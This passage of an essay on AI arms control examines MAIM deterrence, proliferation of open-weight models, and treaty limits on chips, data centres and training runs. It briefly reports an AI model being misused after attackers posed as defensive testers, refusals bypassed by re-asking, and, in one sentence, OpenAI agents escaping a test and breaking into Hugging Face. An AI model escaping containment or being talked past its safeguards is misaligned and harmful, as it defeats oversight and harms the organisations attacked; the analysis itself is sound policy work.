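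Critics also complain that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence often works without them. As an example, they note that no enemy has shut down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the US government has never said precisely what would trigger a response. The example is weak because an enemy could have many reasons other than deterrence for leaving the grid alone.

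Perhaps the most serious problem arises as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But these projects need strong security to stop criminals and foreign spies from stealing model weights. A state could in principle guard the weights closely and leave the power supply exposed, but it would be asking its companies to leave their most expensive assets open to sabotage by rivals.

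Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a path towards agreements, since states that can disrupt each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections and a way to enforce what they agree. This could work if inspections came before the first act of sabotage, but a state whose project had already been sabotaged would have good reason to hide its next data centre.

### A cap that freezes one side's lead

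Even if rivalry in AI weakens stability, stopping the rivalry may not strengthen it. The benefit is most doubtful under a cap that fixes each country's computing power at its present level when one country has much more than the other. Such a cap would stop the race, but it would also prevent the country that is behind from catching up.

Whether the laggard has more or less reason to attack depends on what the gap allows the leader to do. Suppose again that the laggard's L1 is 60 and its L2 is 100, and that its W is 20 while the race is still running because it expects to fall further behind. Its trigger is then 0.5. If the cap leaves it somewhat poorer but keeps its nuclear forces safe, W might fall to 10, which would raise the trigger to about 0.56 and make war less likely. But if the leader already has enough computing power to threaten those forces, the cap makes the threat permanent.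 W might then rise to 40, which would lower the trigger to about 0.33 and make war more likely.

Fearon's argument suggests that the first case is more common, because an economic lead does not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. However, Mueller thinks China might be patient if it can follow the leader and catch up later, and a cap would remove that reason to wait by forbidding it to catch up. The Cold War partly supports this worry. The Soviet Union built enough weapons to close the gap while the United States was trying to lock in its lead, and the main treaties came afterward.

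Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form than its wording suggests. Rivalry is most dangerous when it affects hidden nuclear forces, command networks or the time leaders have to decide, or when it leads one side to believe it will soon be defenceless. A limit helps if it reduces those dangers for both countries, whether or not it leaves them equal in chips (what the laggard would want in return is a separate question). If a cap froze the laggard's data centres but left the leader free to improve its submarine tracking, it would end the race in computing power and still make a first strike more tempting.

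## Proliferation: what spreads, to whom and how fast

The second premise is that proliferation adds danger of its own. Proliferation here means the spread of dangerous capabilities to recipients that did not already have them, which excludes most of the spread of AI. For example, the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American models to Chinese open-weight ones and cut its coding costs by 90 per cent, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, but this is ordinary diffusion of a useful technology. A state that improves a capability it already has is building up, which the first premise covers, rather than proliferating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reflects this difference by letting five states keep nuclear weapons and forbidding its other members to acquire them.

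Legitimate and harmful uses are harder to separate with AI, because a model that writes code well enough for a bank can usually also look for flaws in other people's code. Whether its spread counts as proliferation depends on what the recipient could already do. The same model may add nothing to the capabilities of American or Chinese intelligence services but a great deal to those of a gang of extortionists.

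### Whose hands are the wrong ones

People who want to keep AI out of the wrong hands may be thinking of a rival great power, a sanctioned state, an armed group or a criminal gang. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) distinguishes two policies that are both called containment. One denies a technology to a near-equal competitor, as the United States did to China with its chip controls of October 2022. The other keeps a shared danger from spreading, which requires China's help.

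Against a rival, the natural rule is an export control, which the leading state and its allies can adopt without the rival's consent. Against a smaller state under sanctions, such as North Korea, the great powers could work together in a suppliers' club. The Strategist suggests adding language models to the remit of one such club, the Australia Group, which governments founded during the Iran-Iraq war to obstruct the flow of ingredients for chemical weapons.

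Armed groups can't train a leading model themselves, so they depend on what others publish, sell or fail to guard. The useful rules against them therefore cover publication, laboratory security and the sale of dangerous materials. A treaty does least to stop criminals, who use whatever is cheap and often live in states that tolerate them. Police work, account bans and faster fixes for software flaws matter more against crime.

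The Strategist doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation regime while enforcing another one against China. The Cold War offers some encouragement, since Washington and Moscow drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together even though the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc for four decades through a committee called CoCom. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear bombs by then, whereas Washington would be asking China to police the spread of advanced AI models while denying it the chips to build them.

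### Five routes to a new holder

A state or company may develop the capability independently. Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, out of general release. But it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. A transfer rule can slow independent development only by restricting its inputs, for example by stopping chip smuggling.

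A developer may also publish a model's weights, and nobody can undo that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor requests, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. These measures depend on controlling access, so they stop working once outsiders have the weights. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and someone who holds the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers got past the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without reversing this training, by asking again a few times.

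Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that a configuration Mozilla published for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. Few armed groups own that much hardware, though they might rent it. Smaller open models run on a single server but are noticeably weaker.

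Export licences do not prevent theft. Stolen or leaked model weights have the same effect as published ones if whoever takes them shares the file. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. A spy agency would more likely keep its copy secret. That would add only one holder, but other governments would not know about it.

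A developer can distil a stronger model without access to its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But a person familiar with Z.ai's work said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's next flagship model, which suggests that distillation matters.

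The last route is purchase. A buyer can get a drone with targeting software, or a hacking tool with a model already connected, without being able to build either. Export licences suit this route best because there is a seller and an identifiable product.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

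That test favours open models. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, both of which would make the true gap larger. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

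An average over many skills may also hide the ones that matter for security. In July 2026 AISI published a separate estimate for hacking, based on DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program without its source code. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months.

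The institute then had the models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. The institute therefore estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The seven-month figure is weaker evidence because it rests on only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

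It cautioned that open models might not soon repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Later tests support that caution. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. Yet it completed all 32 steps of the network attack once in ten attempts. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

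The performance gap between restricted and open models is less reassuring when cost is considered, because an attacker who can afford ten tries with a weaker model may not need the stronger one. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could attack two simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which is restricted to approved users, met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and two or three dollars with DeepSeek.

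The lag could also grow. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses overseas computing power. Ding and Anderson describe another cause in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. In late 2026, Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs. China's Ministry of Commerce had just proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Chinese laboratories could therefore catch up with American ones while the models they publish fall further behind.

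### What the lag means for a treaty

If a treaty takes T months to negotiate and open models trail closed ones by L months, then on the day the treaty is ready, anyone can download models as capable as those the leading laboratories had at month T − L. The members of the UN weapons convention have given themselves about two years to reach an accord on autonomous weapons, so T is about 24. With a lag of four to seven months, the public would have the capabilities that the leading laboratories had reached by month 17 to 20. The capabilities that prompted the talks would have been public for 17 to 20 months.

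A treaty that listed today's dangerous models would come too late even if every state signed it. Negotiators could instead define a level of danger that no model has reached and require developers to test for it before publishing a model. They would also need a technical body that could revise the tests without reopening the treaty, or a promise not to publish while the talks continued. All of these measures depend on recognising a dangerous capability before any model has it. The calculation also covers only what a model can supply, such as a design for a nuclear weapon, and not the plutonium needed to build one.

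The lag is more immediately useful to defenders, who can use the most capable closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. But repairs take time to reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### Evidence of harm

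In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Claude is a closed model, and keeping its weights private let Anthropic notice the attackers and ban their accounts, but did not prevent them from using its capabilities.

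A supplier has no such power over someone who runs an open model. In October 2026 a China-linked group targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight using ARTEX, a program that gives language models hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks. It relied mainly on DeepSeek, according to *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, and iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. A human operator directed the attacks throughout. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code that month because of its misuse, but copies still circulate.

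If the group works for the Chinese state, its use of a Chinese model is closer to build-up than to proliferation. The extortion gangs that Google has seen using ARTEX since late August fit the definition of proliferation better, as does the individual whom CrowdStrike suspects of attacking South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft and Google have independently found ARTEX in use. The reports don't establish how many of these victims the attackers would have reached without AI.

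In biology, a better-designed study found much weaker signs of harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either language models or only ordinary internet sources. Together, the tasks modelled the process of building a virus from genetic material. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

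The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis estimated its advantage at about 1.4 times, with an uncertainty range from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling. Since only four or five people in each group finished the sequence, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virologists, but it doesn't show what late-2026 models would do or how much they would help someone with training.

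### The case for wide access

Opponents of restrictions argue that defenders need powerful models too, and that most defenders are not on any list of approved users. Their best example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face had turned to open models because it could not access sufficiently capable frontier ones.

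There is also some evidence of how much access helps. In a study described by Mediafax, 13 large American firms to which Anthropic had given Mythos Preview disclosed about 120 per cent more software flaws than Chinese technology firms, which had no access. Compared with large non-Chinese firms, the gain was only about 40 per cent, and some of it may reflect Anthropic's choice of firms. Still, a model that helps JPMorgan Chase find flaws would presumably also help a hospital that was not given access. Critics quoted by The Next Web respond that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

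The other argument is that if only a few companies may hold the best models, they and their governments decide who else can use them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the state favouring one kind of model is more dangerous than open models themselves. Governments without a leading laboratory have a concrete reason to worry about losing access. SC Media notes that in 2026 Washington restricted access to the latest versions of Mythos through an export control directive, which it later lifted. A country that depended on the model for its defence could have lost access overnight, whereas nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded.

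Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that offensive hacking ability can no longer be confined to well-meaning users. That goes too far, because if open models are half a year behind, restricting the leading models delays the spread of their abilities by half a year. That delay is useful if defenders use it.

In cybersecurity, this suggests delaying a model's release rather than keeping it secret permanently, and giving early access to many more defenders than present programmes admit. Biology is different because people cannot install a patch against a new virus. The evidence of harm is weaker there, but the case for withholding a dangerous model indefinitely is stronger, because a mistake would do far more harm and the model would help defenders much less.

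### Release decisions and anticipatory arms control

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that a laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can now directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Companies develop the relevant capabilities, often before regulators understand them, and restraint becomes much harder after release. They therefore propose anticipatory arms control, which seeks restraint before a technology takes a military form or becomes hard to restrict.

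They think AI is more likely to help a technically advanced state build a nuclear weapon than a terrorist with a "bomb in a cave". A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, precision manufacturing and a means of delivery, none of which a chatbot can provide, but AI might help a state that already has some of these get past the remaining bottlenecks. In their view, the usual debate focuses on the wrong dangers, with one camp worried about such terrorists and another about human extinction. In biology, they are concerned about models combined with cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers. Inspectors might not know where to look until dangerous work was well under way.

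Existing treaties are poorly placed to respond. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification. To fill the gap, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from laboratories, governments and universities to Pacific Grove, California, in April 2026. The organisers modelled the meeting on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists addressed the risks of recombinant DNA. After the Pacific Grove meeting, the organisers issued seven principles. One calls for meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and another requires AI developers to help govern risks in advance. A second conference is planned for April 2027.

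The principles don't specify which capability should stop a release, who would test for it or what would happen to a company that published anyway. Shaw and colleagues admit that many firms don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility, and that a process run by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. Restraint by companies becomes arms control in the usual sense only when states agree to require it or at least rely on it.

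Even so, the speed of the spread makes their argument hard to dismiss. The laboratory that trains a model can restrict it before it becomes public in six months, whereas a treaty that takes two years would come too late. The same speed limits what one laboratory can achieve alone, because its restraint works only until a competitor publishes a similar model. Chinese developers matter most because they publish the leading open models. In August, Webster observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. In December, DeepSeek adopted a framework that restricts the publication of its most capable weights under certain conditions, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company can change that policy at any time, but two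 governments could turn this kind of early restraint into a common rule.

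## Limits on production

The third premise is that rules on production and transfer can limit both the rivalry and the spread. Production rules act earlier than laboratories, which can withhold a model only after training it, and customs officers, who can stop a product only after someone has made it. But because nobody can count dangerous capabilities, negotiators have to write production rules in terms of things that someone can count.

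### What a rule has to specify

A production rule needs an item, a unit of count, a ceiling or reporting level, and a provision for existing stock. In the 1972 interim agreement known as SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit long-range ballistic missiles. They counted launchers instead, because a satellite can photograph a silo but not the missiles in a warehouse. They froze the number of launchers, and each side kept what it had. They set no limit on warheads, so both sides continued to fit several to each missile.

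AI has no unit as convenient as the silo.

| Item | Unit of count | Ceiling or reporting level | Existing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips, adjusted for speed | Yearly output | Millions of chips already sold, some with no known owner |
| Data centres | Computing speed or electrical power | Largest permitted site, or smallest site that owners must declare | Large sites are well known, small ones are not |
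| Training runs | Total operations | Size above which developers must report a run or may not start it | Finished models, including public ones that nobody can recall |
| Autonomous weapons | Airframes or launchers | A number, or zero for a banned type | Remotely piloted weapons that new software could convert |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, is the strictest design that anyone has worked out in detail. Its drafters, who work at MIRI, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they believe it would probably lead to human extinction. No government has adopted that aim, but the draft is useful because it specifies all four parts of the rule for chips, data centres and training runs.

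### Chips

Chips are easiest to count in the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. To print the circuits, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data fast enough, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, name just three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package, which no other firm can do at comparable scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories needed for AI chips at fewer than 20.

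Monitors at those factories could therefore see nearly every new chip. A factory for leading chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. An agreement would also have to include China's own growing supply chain. Taiwan's position is awkward because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it already admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip plants.

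The MIRI draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it stores each number in 16 bits. It works faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the rule must also specify the precision. There is no sharp line between AI chips and others. Current AI chips differ from other chips in their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, but designers could change both.

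The existing stock of AI chips is harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to begin with a registry that gives each leading chip a unique identity. If the registry covered only new chips, the unregistered ones would gradually matter less, since a chip's working life is typically a few years. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. Their figures support this, since on their assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s could complete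 a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs have now probably passed that size.

### Data centres

Large data centres are easy to spot because satellites can photograph their cooling equipment and power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that power level, though most of these probably do ordinary computing. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 100 kilowatts, roughly the power drawn by 100 H100-equivalents, which fit in a shipping container.

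The rule must also define where one data centre ends, because two buildings on opposite sides of a road may work as a single computer. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their connections carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same task. This is meant to stop an owner from dividing a large site on paper.

A cap on sites is also weaker because developers are learning to spread a training run over several distant clusters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make them harder to use in training a large model. If that failed, inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters and intrude on more owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that tracking data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, but that an agreement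 between rivals should track the chips. That seems right, since a rival has the motive and the means to build an undeclared site.

### Training runs

The natural unit for limiting a training run is the total number of operations, which developers can estimate in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. Scher and colleagues chose it as a measurable proxy for what a model can do. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict those with confidence before training.

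A limit on training needs a careful definition of what counts as training. The MIRI draft includes any process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, including later training that refines a finished model. Otherwise a developer could split one large run into several small ones. Distillation, in which one model learns from another, raises a related problem. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed about 3 per cent of the original training computation. If the rule counts only the distillation run, the developer gets most of the benefit of a forbidden run without conducting one.

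Proposed ceilings on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list four plans that would forbid runs above a fixed size: the MIRI draft at 10^24 operations, another at 10^25, and two at 10^27. The highest ceiling would have allowed nearly every run so far, while the lowest would have forbidden runs that many developers completed in 2025. The gap mostly reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI already is, and measuring computation better would not settle that disagreement.

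### Autonomous weapons

No proposal for counting autonomous weapons is as detailed as these. Such weapons are hard to count because their autonomy lies in the software. If a treaty allowed a thousand autonomous drones and any number of remotely piloted ones, an armed force could exceed the limit overnight by updating the software on its remotely piloted drones.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles, since an observer cannot tell from a closed silo whether a missile carries one warhead or ten. In SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but never ratified, they agreed that if either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type would count as carrying them. A treaty on drones could likewise count every drone of a type as autonomous if one had ever attacked a target on its own in a test. Armed forces would object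 because the rule would cover many drones that still have a human pilot. The rule would also miss any type whose tests stayed secret.

A numerical ceiling might work for large uncrewed aircraft and ships, because they are expensive and few, and governments already count their crewed equivalents. Small drones are cheap, and a factory that makes them for farmers or film crews can also supply an army, so a ban on particular uses or targets looks more practical for them than a ceiling.

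### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues divide training runs into three bands by the number of operations they use. Developers could carry out runs below 10^22 operations freely. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report it beforehand, hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, use only approved techniques and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The upper limit was already below the state of the art in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations.

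The draft is more lenient toward existing models. In mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the ceiling, and many were public. The draft allows people to keep running them but forbids further training that takes more than 10^23 operations. This concession is realistic, but it leaves a good deal of capability outside the limits.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds but a different procedure. A run in the middle band may go ahead if the international agency has not responded within 30 days. In the later version, either great power's inspectors can block the other side's run by withholding their signatures. This veto gives stronger assurance against cheating, but it would also let Washington or Beijing obstruct a competitor's harmless product.

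The rules on where chips are kept support the limits on training. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and register every chip in them, and must update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.

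The drafters chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in under three hours, so a limit on training means little without control over the large sites. But clusters of 16 would be very hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect difficulty below about 100 chips, and their timetable schedules the registration of clusters of 16 for the second year. This is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline for any larger cluster.

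Monitors would follow each new chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to a declared site. Factories that monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also cap the world's annual output. The cap would let owners replace ageing chips but prevent a state from stockpiling for a breakout, which is a move to a decisive forbidden capability before others can respond.

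Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready for this and outline a six-stage route. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure first. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate binding limits and test monitoring, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect. The last two stages cover making superintelligence safe and then building it. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and it gives no reason why governments that had exchanged information would then accept a ban.

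### Declaring large runs without capping them

The second stage could also be a separate agreement. Each government would tell the other before one of its developers began a training run above an agreed size or deployed the resulting model. Once a year, each would confidentially describe the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of its most important systems. They would not hand over model weights or algorithms.

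Mistakes in setting a reporting threshold do much less harm than mistakes in setting a ban. If the threshold is too low, developers have to file more reports, whereas a ban that starts too low blocks products and experiments. Governments can therefore set the reporting threshold well below anything they consider dangerous and adjust it as they learn. They don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, and a country that is behind can still try to catch up.

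A duty to report training runs also does less than a cap on them. Notice of a run reduces the chance that a government will be surprised by a rival's progress or mistake a commercial project for a military one, but it does not protect missiles from attack or stop models from spreading. It could also increase fear, because a government that learns its rival has started a run ten times larger than any before has new reason to expect that it will be helpless later. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the sabotage doctrine of Hendrycks and colleagues, a saboteur could use the same notice to decide when to strike. A reporting duty would suit two governments that mainly want to avoid misunderstanding each other. If either believes that the next run will be decisive, it is likely to want a cap or to act alone.

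### How a threshold erodes

A compute threshold limits operations, but governments care about what a model can do. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation every year. If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C/r^t after t years. The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that need not be declared under the MIRI draft, would then need to train it.

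| Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | Time until the requirement falls to 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years | 22 years |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Sixteenfold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 years | 9 months |

At the slowest rate, small clusters would be unable to reproduce today's leading models for a long time, but at the fastest, someone could reproduce one within three years using half a million dollars' worth of chips that don't require inspection. The calculation leaves out memory, which would be a real obstacle because the draft also limits how much memory an undeclared cluster may have.

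Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which goes back to a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the necessary computation halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to about 2.7 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report* gives two to six times, so the sixfold rate is at the top of the conventional range.

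The sixteenfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It is the median of several trend lines, each of which tracks the fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that earlier models had already reached. This is the relevant rate for a treaty meant to keep others from reproducing a forbidden model below the threshold. The author expects a rate of about 20 over the following year but would not be surprised by anything from two to 200.

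All these estimates are weak. Such trend lines often rest on a handful of models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits them to as few as three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author concedes that progress may have been up to nine times slower than one of his own papers found, because that paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Negotiators can rely on the direction of the trend but should not write a specific rate into a treaty.

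A cap on training computation might itself slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains come from a few inventions whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. In its experiments, as Epoch AI recounts, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller if computation had not grown. If so, a rule that kept training runs small would also keep developers from getting many of these gains.

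That is somewhat encouraging for a cap, but the largest experiments in the study used 10^18 operations, so the extrapolation to 10^23 extends five orders of magnitude beyond them. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap, partly by using existing large models to write it.

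### Capability gained while a model runs

A threshold on training also does not cover improvements in performance made afterwards. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better with more time. A user can also run a model many times and keep the best result. Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither counts as training under the MIRI draft.

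Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. He adds that very long computations might still require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. This monitoring would limit projects that need large clusters, such as using thousands of copies of a model for AI research, but would do little to stop a gang that needs a few copies for a week.

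If running a particular model is dangerous in itself, governments would have to control even small clusters and check what people use them for. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, and concludes that it is much easier never to train such a model. His argument is strong for models that do not exist yet, but a production rule comes too late for those that developers have already trained and published.

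### Lower thresholds, capability tests and chip caps

One way to deal with erosion is to lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can do this immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This procedure is fast enough, but each reduction brings more universities and small companies under the rule, and eventually the largest permitted training run would be small enough for ordinary consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that a long halt would fail without the ban. Their own figures make this hard to dispute and give reason to expect that a compute threshold without such a ban would last a few years at most.

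Capability tests would measure danger more directly than a threshold on training compute. Examiners could check whether a small model can plan a cyberattack, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. But they can test a model only once it exists, and Barnett points out that a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model found to be dangerous. Tests are more useful for deciding when to change the threshold. If models trained with 10^23 operations begin to pass tests that once required 10^25, the technical body has evidence for lowering the threshold. Examiners can in turn use the threshold to choose which models to test.

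A cap on chip production would restrain both the training and running of AI models, and chips are the easiest thing to count. But a cap cannot stop software from improving. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, combined growth is 15-fold, and holding computation constant would reduce it to threefold. If efficiency grows 16-fold, the cap would reduce combined growth from 80-fold to 16-fold. A cap could therefore delay AI progress substantially, but it would leave fewer chips for everyone, including users with no interest in large models.

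### The Washington Naval Treaty

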